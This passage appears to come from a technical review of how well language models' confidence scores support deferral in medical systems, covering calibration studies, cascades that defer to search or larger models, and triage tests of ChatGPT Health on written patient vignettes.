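A clinic that had tested Jev on the examination would have expected 1.5% of its accepted answers to be wrong, but 15% were wrong on the rare-disease cases. Jev's average probability matched its accuracy on the examination but exceeded it by 16 percentage points on the rare-disease cases. For Microsoft-Decision-1, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 4% to 27%. Both tests covered rheumatology, so a clinic that checked the models only by specialty would not have anticipated the increase in errors.

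GPT-6 Sol did far better. Its accuracy fell by more than 22 points, but its average confidence also fell, from 0.99 to 0.81, and the share of its answers that passed the threshold dropped from 99% to 44%. All 23 accepted answers were correct. A staged system needs its first model to defer more when questions get harder, as GPT-6 Sol did here. But the evidence is thin, because a sample this small is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%.

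In the other 18 cases, the list lacked the correct diagnosis, so every option was wrong. Under six of the nine combinations of model and settings, the threshold would have accepted at least one wrong choice. Adding "None of the above" to the lists helped little. GPT-6 Sol never selected it, GPT-6 Luna selected it in four of the 18 cases, and Microsoft-Decision-1 selected it in three. Laya, a small open system that did no better than guessing throughout, selected it in nine, but also in 32 of the 52 cases whose lists included the correct diagnosis.

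The candidate diagnoses in these lists came from AI systems that had answered the same cases in free text, so the correct diagnosis was missing whenever none of them had proposed it. A clinic might get similar lists if it used one model to propose diagnoses and another to choose among them. The second model can then give a high probability to the best option on a bad list. That probability measures how an option compares with the others, so when the others are poor, a high value is weak evidence that the patient has that condition.

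### Changes of language

Every question in the Spanish examination also had an English version, which allowed a direct comparison between the two languages. GPT-6 Sol answered 171 of the 172 questions correctly in each. Jev's accuracy was 93.0% in Spanish and 91.9% in English, and 98.5% of its accepted answers were correct in both. No other system showed a detectable difference, but a test of 172 questions could have missed a gap of several percentage points. Spanish is also among the best-represented languages on the internet, so these results are only weak evidence that the systems would perform as well in other languages.

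In older and smaller models, token probability was worse at separating correct from incorrect answers in Chinese. On the licensing examination of mainland China, Bentegeac and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini, compared with 0.71 on the American questions, and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.73. Rescaling the probabilities could not restore this lost discrimination. The Chinese questions were not translations of the American ones, so part of the drop may come from their content. The same problem affects Mariya's comparison of Arabic and English.

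### Medical fine-tuning

In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) found signs that further training on medical material can make a model's confidence estimates on medical questions less accurate. They tested four models on 1,179 questions about medical images. LLaVA-Med, which its developers trained on biomedical images and text, had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.44, compared with 0.33 for LLaVA-NeXT and 0.28 for Molmo, two general-purpose models of the same size.

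Du and colleagues suggest that supervised training on medical data may damage calibration. Their own results make this uncertain, because the fourth model, MedVLM-R1, is also medical and had the lowest ECE, 0.26. Its developers used reinforcement learning, so the type of training may matter more than the subject. LLaVA-Med is also built on an earlier generation of LLaVA than LLaVA-NeXT is, so a fair test would compare one model before and after medical training. Testoni and Calixto's results are similar but also inconclusive. Their two biomedical language models often seemed overconfident, and the models' confidence scores were not consistently better than those of general models.

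Stated confidence did not usefully separate right answers from wrong ones in any of the four image models, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.56. Du and colleagues reduced LLaVA-Med's ECE to 0.26 by warning it of punishment for confident errors, challenging its answer and letting a separate language model revise the score. This made the scores less overconfident, but the AUROC rose only to 0.55, so a clinic still could not have used them to choose which answers to defer.

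### Examination questions, patients and training data

Examiners try to write complete questions with one defensible answer, but patients leave out relevant details, add irrelevant ones and sometimes ask the wrong question. A confidence threshold is therefore more likely to work on an examination than in a clinic. The best models also make almost no errors on examinations. GPT-6 Sol made one on the 172 rheumatology questions, which is too few to estimate its calibration. Even that one is disputed, since the official answer dates from 2011–12 and may no longer reflect good practice, and several other systems also disagreed with it.

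Disputed answers can also make a model look more overconfident than it is. In PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, a single human annotator matches the expert labels only 78.0% of the time. GPT-6 Sol matched them 78.2% of the time with an average confidence of 92.3%. Some of that 14-point gap is surely overconfidence, but some may be reasonable disagreement with the labels. Models chose "maybe" for only about a quarter of the questions that experts had labeled "maybe".

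A further concern is that models may have seen public questions in training. Llama-3-8B scored 75.0% on Tahermazandarani's MedMCQA questions, close to GPT-4o's 78.4%, but only 48.4% on the licensing questions that Omar and colleagues used, where GPT-4o scored 73.8%. Exposure to MedMCQA during training would explain the difference, though the prompts and subjects also varied. There was less sign of this problem in rheumatology, where Jev, GPT-6 Luna and Clef scored within four points of their results on older questions when given 30 from the three most recent examinations. But all of those questions were public before the models were tested, and 60 of the 70 case descriptions came from published reports.

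Memorised questions make a benchmark understate how overconfident a model is on new questions. Suppose a model gives 100 answers a confidence of about 0.9, and half of them are to questions it has memorised. If it gets all 50 of those right and 40 of the other 50, its accuracy on the benchmark is 90% and it appears perfectly calibrated at that score. On patients' messages, which it cannot have memorised, answers with the same score would be right only 80% of the time.

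## Experiments with systems that route by confidence

A staged system benefits from a good confidence score only if its second stage does better than the first on the cases passed to it. Researchers have to build both stages and measure them together to test this. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of a system whose second stage is a document search. A language model answers a medical question from memory if its confidence is high, and reads retrieved documents first if it is low.

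### Searching only when confidence is low

The model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, computes a probability for each option of a multiple-choice question. The system subtracts the second-highest probability from the highest and uses this *margin* as the confidence score. If the margin reaches a threshold, the system returns the top option. Otherwise it retrieves the five documents most similar to the question, adds them to the prompt, has the model answer again and returns the new answer. With a threshold of 0.40, the system would keep the original answer if the top two probabilities were 0.70 and 0.20, but would search for documents if they were 0.50 and 0.30.

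She and her colleagues took 500 questions from each of three sets. MedQA has US medical licensing questions with four options, the medical part of MMLU-Pro has health and biology questions with three to ten options, and MedXpertQA has specialist questions with ten options. The 10,000 documents the system searched came from MedQA's training data, not the medical literature, so they matched only the MedQA questions.

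| Question set | Right without search | Right when always searching | AUROC of the margin | Errors that search corrected | Right answers that search spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 | 23 | 17 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 | 11 | 13 |
| MedXpertQA | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 | 66 | 13 |

Search added 11.2 percentage points on MedXpertQA, where the margin ranked answers no better than chance. On MedQA the margin ranked answers well, but search added only 2.4 points. It corrected 23 answers and spoiled 17, a difference that could easily be chance. The MedQA counts and accuracies don't quite agree, since a net gain of six answers in 500 is 1.2 points, not 2.4, but the gain on MedXpertQA is large by either measure.

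She and her colleagues conclude that confidence fails as a guide on the very questions where search helps most. They recommend searching every time unless someone has tested the confidence score on that kind of question. This advice is sensible when a search takes a second or two, but much harder to follow when the second stage is review by a nurse.

### How far the result supports the conclusion

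The paper describes the margin on MedQA as well calibrated, but its evidence is the AUROC, which measures discrimination, and it reports no calibration error for any of the sets. The experiments showed that the margin stopped ranking right answers above wrong ones, which rescaling can't fix.

Guessing explains part of the drop in AUROC, but not why it fell all the way to chance. Suppose the model knew some of the MedXpertQA answers and guessed among ten options on the rest. To get 14.8% right, it would have to know 5.3% of the answers and guess another 9.5% correctly, which is about 27 known answers and 47 lucky guesses out of 74 right answers. No confidence score can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so even a score that picked out every known answer would have an AUROC of only about 0.68. With so few right answers, the measured 0.506 is uncertain by about 0.07 in either direction,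 but even the top of that range is well below 0.68.

A poor ranking also does less harm when nearly every answer is wrong. If the margin had perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, the system would have searched only on the 426 questions the model got wrong. It would have kept the 66 corrections, avoided spoiling 13 of the 74 right answers, and finished with 28% right, only two points above the 26% it got by always searching. A model that is right 15% of the time should have low margins on almost every question. If it did, the system would search nearly every time, and the poor ranking would hardly matter.

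If margins stay high on questions the model can't answer, a threshold chosen on familiar questions will let wrong answers through. She and colleagues tried thresholds from 0 to 1 on each set and kept the best, rather than carrying a threshold over from one set to another. On MedXpertQA the best threshold was 1.00, which is equivalent to always searching.

A smaller test on 200 of the questions gives weak evidence that margins did stay high. Routing by margin got 17.5% right, compared with 19.4% for searching at random and 27.0% for always searching. But the method section says the researchers could choose a threshold of 1.00, in which case their best result would have been at least 27.0%. The 17.5% must come from a different threshold, which the paper does not give.

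### Other confidence scores and attempted corrections

The test on 200 questions also compared five confidence scores. Three of them, the highest probability, the margin and the entropy, came from the option probabilities. These three measure nearly the same thing, and their AUROCs were between 0.390 and 0.394. Stated confidence on a five-point scale had an AUROC of 0.391, and agreement among five sampled answers had 0.522. With only about 30 right answers in the sample, each figure is uncertain by about 0.11, so it is not clear that any score was worse than chance. She and colleagues tested agreement and stated confidence for this model only on MedXpertQA, so there is no evidence that these two scores worked on easier questions.

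The researchers then tried to correct the margin, but none of their corrections raised its AUROC above 0.507 on MedXpertQA. Two of them could not have raised it at all. One reversed the order of the scores, which necessarily changes an AUROC of 0.506 to 0.494. The other stretched the ranks without reordering them, which leaves the AUROC unchanged, as does temperature scaling with two options.

A more serious attempt, reweighting by density ratio, estimates how much each question resembles those in MedQA and adjusts the margin accordingly, assuming that confidence is more reliable on familiar-looking questions. On MedXpertQA this gave an AUROC of 0.503. The questions all looked about equally unlike MedQA, so the weights did little to predict which ones the model would get right. Combining the density ratios with the stretched ranks gave the best result, 0.507. On MMLU-Pro, reweighting by density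 ratio alone cut the AUROC from 0.891 to 0.160.

### Five larger models

She and colleagues repeated the confidence measurements on five much larger models, using stated confidence and 200 questions from each set.

| Model | Errors on MedQA | AUROC, MedQA | Right, MedXpertQA | AUROC, MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 11 | 0.869 | 57.5% | 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 10 | 0.842 | 45.0% | 0.538 |
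| MiniMax-M2.5 | 26 | 0.815 | 31.0% | 0.532 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8 | 0.542 | 41.0% | 0.408 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 18 | 0.461 | 30.5% | 0.493 |

The results for Qwen3.7-Plus, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.5 are better evidence than the main experiment. Their AUROCs fell by 0.26 to 0.30, which is unlikely to be noise, and they answered enough specialist questions correctly that guessing can't be the main reason for the drop. By the same calculation as before, a model that gets 45% right on ten-option questions could reach an AUROC of about 0.93, but GLM-5.1 reached 0.538.

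DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 don't show the same decline because their AUROCs were already near chance on MedQA, so a change in the questions can't fully explain their low AUROCs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made only eight errors on MedQA, so its AUROC there could be off by 0.2 in either direction. Difficulty doesn't fully explain the other models' results either. On MMLU-Pro, the five models answered 88% to 93.5% of questions correctly, but their AUROCs were only 0.485 to 0.674, although these were also based on few errors.

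The replication covers only half of the claimed paradox, since She and colleagues do not report how the larger models performed with search. The documents may or may not have helped Qwen3.7-Plus, which got 57.5% of the specialist questions right without them. The collapse may not occur in every recent model. In the study by Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, GPT-6 Sol's stated confidence ranked answers almost as well on difficult published cases as on examination questions.

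### Medical systems in which deferral helped

Routing by confidence has worked in several medical experiments. In ConfTriage, Islam and colleagues' lung-nodule system, the language model and the image network together classified 86.9% of nodules correctly. The best language model alone, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, classified 83.0% correctly, and the image network alone 85.1%. Each stage therefore corrected some of the other's errors, although the combined system classified only about 17 more of the 955 nodules correctly than the image network alone.

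Calibration mainly let the language model settle more cases. The model settled 65.5% of cases using its raw stated confidence and 76.5% after Platt scaling, with almost the same overall performance. The system accepted a verdict if the calibrated probability of malignancy was at most 0.22 or at least 0.78.

All 955 nodules came from one public collection of scans. Islam and colleagues fitted the scaling on some patients and tested the system on others, but they chose the threshold from predictions on the whole collection. They also left out nodules that radiologists had placed in the middle of the five-point malignancy scale. A clinic would most want the system to defer these ambiguous cases, so leaving them out probably makes the first stage look better than it would in practice. The researchers mention that an earlier type of image system did worse on scans from another collection, but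 they did not test their own system that way. They give a statistical guarantee, an error rate of at most 25.6% in the worst of five test groups, but it holds only for new cases drawn from the same population.

Strong and colleagues deferred cases to people and gave them advice with each one. Their model, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, read spinal MRI reports and estimated the chance that the spinal canal or a nerve passage was narrowed at a given level. It also wrote the main reason for and against that finding. A probe on the model's hidden states had an expected calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.27 for the probability the model stated, and was better for choosing which cases to defer.

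In a pilot study, 20 biomedical researchers judged the 30 cases on which the model was least certain. Participants who disagreed with the model saw its reasoning and could then change their answer. Every participant became more accurate with this advice, and on average they did better than the model alone. They were also more likely to change their answers when the model was right than when it was wrong, which somewhat eases the concern, described earlier, about people copying a model's errors. But participants who made the same mistake as the model saw no advice, so the procedure could not correct shared errors.

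None of the 20 participants specialised in spinal disorders, and a specialist might gain less from the advice. The cases came from the same set of 100 reports that supplied the training data, and Strong and colleagues describe their data as in-distribution. The pilot shows that advice can help people judge uncertain cases, but it does not show that the model would defer an unfamiliar report.

*Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (Lazem and Teahan, 2026) tests a third system, in which a compressed model defers to its own full-sized version. The compressed model decided whether to accept or reject findings extracted from patients' case descriptions. The researchers chose a margin threshold so that at most 5% of the decisions the compressed model settled without deferring would differ from the full model's. They tested 11 models on new patients from the same collection,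 and the limit held overall.

It did not hold within each type of decision. When the compressed OpenBioLLM-70B rejected a finding, the full model disagreed 17.4% of the time. Separate thresholds for acceptances and rejections solved this, but three of the models then had to defer every rejection. Disagreement is also a narrower measure than error, because it misses mistakes that both versions make.

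A model with low confidence can also ask the patient another question. *Med-CAM* (Halevy, Ghate and colleagues, 2025) simulated consultations in which a patient reveals symptoms only when asked, using cases based on MedQA and four small open models. One of its scores compares the probability of the model's answer with the probability of the answer it gives when "N/A" replaces the patient's details. If the two are similar, the patient's details had little effect on the answer. For three of the four models, answers accepted by this score were more accurate than those accepted by stated confidence, by up to 28 percentage points. But the researchers picked the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on development questions, as long as the model answered at least three of them, so a model could score well while answering too few questions to be much use to a clinic.

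Some systems let the model answer "uncertain" instead of using a confidence score. *PSEBench* (2026) tests this on reports of patient-safety incidents, including 257 for which "uncertain" is the correct verdict. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 used that verdict, while GPT-5 classed more than 65% of the uncertain cases as reportable. MedGemma 27B, a model trained for medicine, never answered "uncertain" and classed 98.4% of these cases as reportable. A clinic that relied on an "uncertain" verdict to trigger human review would get almost no deferrals from MedGemma.

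### A second stage weaker than the first

A larger model does not always make a better second stage, though developers often assume it does. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, Li (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to read reports of randomized trials and judge whether a treatment significantly raised an outcome, significantly lowered it or made no significant difference. The model was right on 92.69% of 1,218 test questions and had an expected calibration error of only 0.017. The second stage was Gemma 4 31B, a general model nearly eight times as large but not trained on this task, and it was right on 87.52%.

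| Share of questions deferred | Accuracy, least confident deferred first | Accuracy, deferred at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.69% | 92.69% |
| 10% | 93.35% | 92.18% |
| 20% | 91.71% | 91.66% |
| 30% | 89.66% | 91.14% |
| 50% | 87.68% | 90.11% |

Deferring the least confident 10% of answers gave eight more correct answers across 1,218 questions, which may be due to chance. Deferring more made the system worse, and at 30% or more, deferring questions at random would have worked better.

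The confidence score worked well. When the small model deferred a fifth of its answers, 97.4% of the ones it kept were right. The 243 deferred questions included 64 of the small model's 89 errors, and it would have answered the other 74% correctly. Gemma answered only 69% of the deferred questions correctly, because the questions that were hard for the small model were also hard for Gemma. Deferring more questions meant giving Gemma questions that the small model almost always got right.

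A perfect rule would have deferred only the 37 questions that the small model got wrong and Gemma got right, for an accuracy of 95.7%. Gemma got 100 questions wrong that the small model got right. Li also trained a rule to predict which questions to defer, but it did no better than the confidence score. An earlier version of the small model lost accuracy at every deferral rate tested, so Li released the final version without deferral.

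*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside medicine. In its system, the strongest model answers first and passes the items it is least confident about to the other models. For three types of error, accuracy was highest when the strongest model passed 20% to 30% of items to the others. For another type, passing items to the others lowered the system's accuracy at every rate tested.

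Li's experiment did not include unfamiliar questions, and Li notes that the model's calibration on other kinds of question has not been measured. The result still matters for clinics that receive unfamiliar questions, because deferral was not worthwhile in the experiment even with good calibration and a sensible threshold.

### When the first stage's confidence is enough

The best deferral rule compares how likely each stage is to be right, but a confidence score estimates this only for the first. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that deferring the least confident answers is optimal if questions rank in the same order by the first model's chance of being right as by its advantage over the second. This holds when the second stage is equally accurate on every question, as an infallible reviewer would be.

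Routing by confidence can fail when the correct answers are unreliable. If physicians disagree almost at random about the urgency of a type of message, no model can predict their verdict. The first model will rightly have low confidence and defer these messages, but deferring them is useless because the second model can't do better. Jitkrittum and colleagues demonstrated this with image classifiers by assigning random labels to up to a quarter of the categories. A rule trained to predict the difference between the two models learned not to defer these images. In another test, however, a trained rule fitted its training data closely but did poorly on new images.

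The effect of shared difficulty can be calculated. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, compares deferring the least confident answers with deferring the same number at random. For two models, the average gain in accuracy over all deferral rates is

$$\Gamma_1 - \Gamma_2, \qquad \Gamma_i = a_i(1-a_i)\left(\mathrm{AUROC}_i - \tfrac12\right),$$

where $a_i$ is the accuracy of model $i$ on all the questions. Both AUROCs use the first model's confidence score. $\mathrm{AUROC}_1$ measures how well it ranks the first model's right answers above its wrong ones, and $\mathrm{AUROC}_2$ does the same for the second model's answers.

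Suppose the first model is right 70% of the time and its score has an AUROC of 0.80 for its own answers. Then $\Gamma_1$ is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.063. If the score is unrelated to whether the second model is right, $\mathrm{AUROC}_2$ is 0.5, $\Gamma_2$ is zero and the average gain is 6.3 percentage points. If instead the second model is right 80% of the time and the same score has an AUROC of 0.70 for its answers, $\Gamma_2$ is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.20, or 0.032, and the average gain falls by about half, to 3.1 percentage points.

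The formula also depends on $\mathrm{AUROC}_2$, which She and colleagues did not measure. Their AUROC of 0.506 for the first answer makes $\Gamma_1$ almost zero, but the margin could still have been useful if it had been low on the questions that search helped the model to answer. $\mathrm{AUROC}_2$ would then have been less than 0.5 and the gain positive. However, no threshold below 1.00 beat constant searching, which suggests that any such benefit was small.

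Bouchard's experiments show that routing by confidence often works on familiar questions. They tested nine confidence scores on five general benchmarks, using eight models from Llama 3.1-8B to GPT-4o. Systems with two models beat the best single model of the same cost by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points. Adding more models gave no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and at most 0.43 points in the rest. Simulations suggested that this was because the models found the same questions difficult. A third model helped on four of the five benchmarks when the simulation used an artificial score that had an AUROC of 0.9 and depended only on whether the current model was right. The benefit did not last when the score also reflected difficulty common to all the models, even at the same AUROC. Bouchard chose the thresholds on questions from the same benchmarks used for testing, so these gains, like those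 of the medical systems, are for familiar questions.

### Thresholds on shifted inputs

Researchers testing a staged system on unfamiliar inputs have to fix its threshold before they change the inputs. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, did this with photographs. A small network classified each image and deferred to a larger one if its confidence was below 0.7. On clean images in ten categories, the system was right 92.2% of the time. The researchers then added noise, blur and other defects to the images.

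With mild noise, the larger network was right on 84% of images and the small one on 67%, so deferral could have corrected many answers. But the small network's confidence no longer reliably identified which images to pass on. Deferral achieved 69% of ideal deferral's gain over random deferral on clean images, and about 35% with mild noise. Mitra and colleagues estimate that poor routing lowered the system's accuracy by about 19 percentage points. With 100 categories and severe noise, however, both networks were right less than 10% of the time, and no routing rule could have helped.

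When the images degraded gradually, the small network deferred less often. On the ten-category images, its deferral rate fell from 50.5% to between 34% and 39%, while the system's accuracy fell from 92.2% to between 80% and 85%. The answers also changed less from one frame to the next, so the system looked steadier even though it was less reliable. If a triage system behaved this way, nurses would see their queue shrink while more wrong answers reached patients.

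*Conformal Cascade* (2026) describes a system of language models that replaces the fixed threshold with a conformal answer set and defers whenever the set contains more than one option. This rule can also fail on unfamiliar questions, because overconfidence can shrink a set that should contain several options to a single wrong one.

Image networks differ from language models, and noise in a photograph is only loosely comparable to an unfamiliar complaint in a text message. Still, Mitra and colleagues applied a fixed threshold to a different kind of case and counted the errors that got through, which none of the medical studies described here did.

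## Triage tests on written patient cases

The routing experiments above used examination questions, scans, trial reports and photographs, but a patient who writes to a clinic usually wants to know how soon to seek care. To test how well models judge this, researchers use *vignettes*, short written cases to which physicians have already assigned an urgency level. The test that attracted the most attention, by Ramaswamy and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The researchers studied ChatGPT Health, a feature for health questions that OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026. They ran the main test from 9 to 11 January, and according to their log, the underlying model was GPT-5-mini with reasoning.

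### ChatGPT Health on 60 vignettes

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. They made 16 variants of each of the 60 versions by changing the patient's race and gender, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care. They entered each variant in a new conversation, which gave 960 responses.

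Three physicians independently used published guidelines to assign the correct urgency level to each of the 60 vignettes, and they agreed closely (kappa 0.90). Half the vignettes were clear cases with one correct level, and the rest were borderline cases for which two adjacent levels were acceptable. "See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours" was acceptable in 38 vignettes, so a system that always gave that answer would have been right 63% of the time. ChatGPT Health was right about 81% of the time. The table shows its results on the clear cases.

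| Correct level | Responses | Right | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | not possible | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | not possible |

Most of the over-triage of home-care cases came from missing measurements. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 95.3% of these cases when given only symptoms and history, and 34.4% when also given measurements. Across all clear cases, measurements raised accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%. They did not help with emergencies, where under-triage was 56.2% with measurements and 46.9% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients who text a clinic rarely have laboratory results, so the symptom-only figures are probably closer to what a clinic would see.

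Reassuring remarks made ChatGPT Health's advice less stable in borderline cases, but there is little sign that they made it more dangerous. It departed from its baseline answer in 8 of 240 borderline responses without such a remark and in 32 of 240 with one, an odds ratio of 11.7. Only 21 of these 40 changes were towards less urgent care, and only three of the 480 responses fell below the range that the physicians accepted. In clear cases that needed care within 48 hours or sooner, under-triage was slightly lower with the remark (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), though the difference could be chance.

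ChatGPT Health also has a safeguard that works like a deferral to a person, a banner that directs users to the American suicide crisis line. The researchers tested it on seven scenarios with suicidal thoughts, and it appeared in 41 of 224 responses. It appeared in 23 of 32 responses to one scenario where the patient had no method in mind, but in only 16 of 96 responses to the three scenarios where the patient did have a method in mind, so the banner evidently doesn't track risk.

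### Textbook and evolving emergencies

The 51.6% under-triage rate represents 33 of 64 responses, which covered only two conditions. ChatGPT Health under-triaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. In all 33, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook ones: stroke, severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. They ran this test on 27 January, and OpenAI may have changed the system since the first test. Over all six conditions, the under-triage rate is 33 of 192, or 17%, compared with 52% for the original two. Both rates depend on which conditions the researchers included, so neither is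 an estimate of the share of real emergencies the system would miss.

The two conditions that caused trouble, asthma and ketoacidosis, were evolving emergencies, in which the danger lies in how the illness is likely to progress. The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, peak flow was 62% of the patient's personal best and carbon dioxide in the blood was slightly raised, a sign of failing breathing. ChatGPT Health mentioned the carbon dioxide as a warning, but then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In at least four of its five errors on ketoacidosis, it named the condition but still advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the lead author describes these as cases "where the danger is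 not immediately obvious".

Textbook emergencies are the easiest cases to think of and label when assembling a calibration set. A clinic that checked ChatGPT Health only on these four would have found no misses, and would then have relied on it for asthma attacks, where it missed 87.5%.

In the second round of review, the same reviewer objected that the 16 variants hardly changed the answers, so the study's 960 trials should not count as 960 separate tests. Ramaswamy and colleagues agreed. The 28 asthma errors are close to one repeated error, and the study can't show how many other evolving emergencies would cause the same error.

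### Whether stated confidence tracked the errors

The prompt required ChatGPT Health to give a confidence figure from 0 to 100% with every answer. A peer reviewer asked whether confidence was related to mis-triage. According to the reply in the peer review file, average confidence was 79.3% in correct answers and 76.1% in mis-triaged ones, and the correlation between confidence and error was −0.15.

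The 3.2-point gap is small relative to the standard deviation of about 8 points within each group. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, the AUROC would be about 0.61. A threshold of 80% would then reduce the rate of wrong triage levels from 19% to 13% among accepted answers, but a clinic would have to defer about 56% of its messages.

When Ramaswamy and colleagues compared variants of the same vignette, they no longer found the relationship. The odds ratio was 0.78 for each ten points of confidence, with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 1.54. They regard this as the proper test and conclude that confidence is "not an informative signal". For a staged system, however, the comparison between vignettes matters more, because the system has to choose among messages from different patients. It benefits if confidence is lower on harder cases, even if confidence does not vary among rewordings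 of one case. There seems to be a weak signal of this kind, but it is less certain than the reported p-value (below 0.001) suggests, because that calculation treats responses to the same vignette as independent.

ChatGPT Health also looks well calibrated on average, but it triaged only 48% of emergencies correctly. The published figures imply a mean confidence of about 79% and an overall accuracy of about 81%. The reply does not give the model's confidence for the 33 emergency responses that were under-triaged. Given the spread of the ratings, their average must have been at least about 59%, and it was probably much closer to 76%.

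In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT Health's released answers to 78 vignettes, including the textbook emergencies and the added suicide scenarios, and gave the same prompts to four small open models. The average confidence in the table follows from the accuracy and calibration gap they report.

| System | Right | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
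| ChatGPT Health | 84.6% | 81.9% | −2.7 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.5% | 77.9% | −1.6 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.1% | 81.3% | +8.2 points |
| Mistral 7B | 59.0% | 77.4% | +18.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 50.0% | 81.2% | +31.2 points |

Marimuthu and colleagues suggest that weaker models are less aware of their errors. A simpler description of the table is that all five systems averaged about 80% confidence, whatever their accuracy. As with the clustered ratings described earlier, the two best systems may look well calibrated only because their accuracy happens to be near 80%. Marimuthu and colleagues report only average gaps between confidence and accuracy, so their results do not show whether any system was more confident when it was right than when it was wrong.

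Among the vignette studies described here, only these two analyses give direct evidence about stated confidence. The others measured whether the urgency level was right, so their evidence on this is indirect.

### The same cases in four formats

An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by Medical Economics objected to the test, arguing that the company had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a single recommendation from a single prompt. Ramaswamy and colleagues had instructed the system to rely only on the message and to choose a letter from A to D even if it would normally ask for more information.

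Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format matters. They gave the 60 vignettes, without the added remarks and obstacles, to GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used either the original wording or a rewrite in a patient's voice with the same facts, and asked for either a letter or a free-text answer. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 then assigned each free-text answer to one of the four levels.

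| Wording and answer | Right, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, with a letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, one letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six points, but under-triage of the emergencies varied threefold. The emergency figures are based on the two versions of the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, so they are much less certain. With the original prompt, every under-triaged response was to the asthma case without measurements.

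The model mattered as well as the format. With the original prompt, the six models sent the asthma patient with measurements to the emergency department in all 12 runs, while ChatGPT Health had done so in only 3 of 16 variants. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that on the plain variant they used, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes, not half of them. But this variant favors ChatGPT Health, because it was the only one of the 16 in which ChatGPT Health sent the asthma patient without measurements to the emergency department.

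No format was always safer. Patient-style messages with free-text answers raised accuracy by 6.4 points on the 17 newly written scenarios in the study's first version, from March 2026, but lowered it by 3.1 points on the original vignettes. The formats differed most on a new asthma case, which was tested 25 times in each format. When the models had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department 4 of 25 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. In free text, all three recommended it every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it every time in both formats.

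Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show a limit of confidence scores based on repeated sampling. The model consistently answered against emergency care when it replied with a letter, but every free-text answer was in favour. A clinic that sampled only one format would have seen consistent answers and missed that they depended on the format.

### Why conditional advice counts as an error

The 50% figure comes largely from how the scale treats conditional advice. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis and no laboratory results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones at once, seeing someone the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not measure them. The four-level scale has no level for same-day care. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had instructed the two judges to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions,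 so the judges often recorded this advice as "24 to 48 hours". The correct level was the emergency department, so these answers counted as under-triage. Every under-triaged free-text answer to a rewritten emergency vignette was scored as "24 to 48 hours".

About 60% of the free-text answers to the rewritten vignettes made more urgent care conditional on something the model did not know, and 37% asked the patient a question. The judges did not always agree on what an answer recommended. Of six answers to the original wording about ketoacidosis without laboratory results, one judge thought one recommended emergency care, and the other thought five did.

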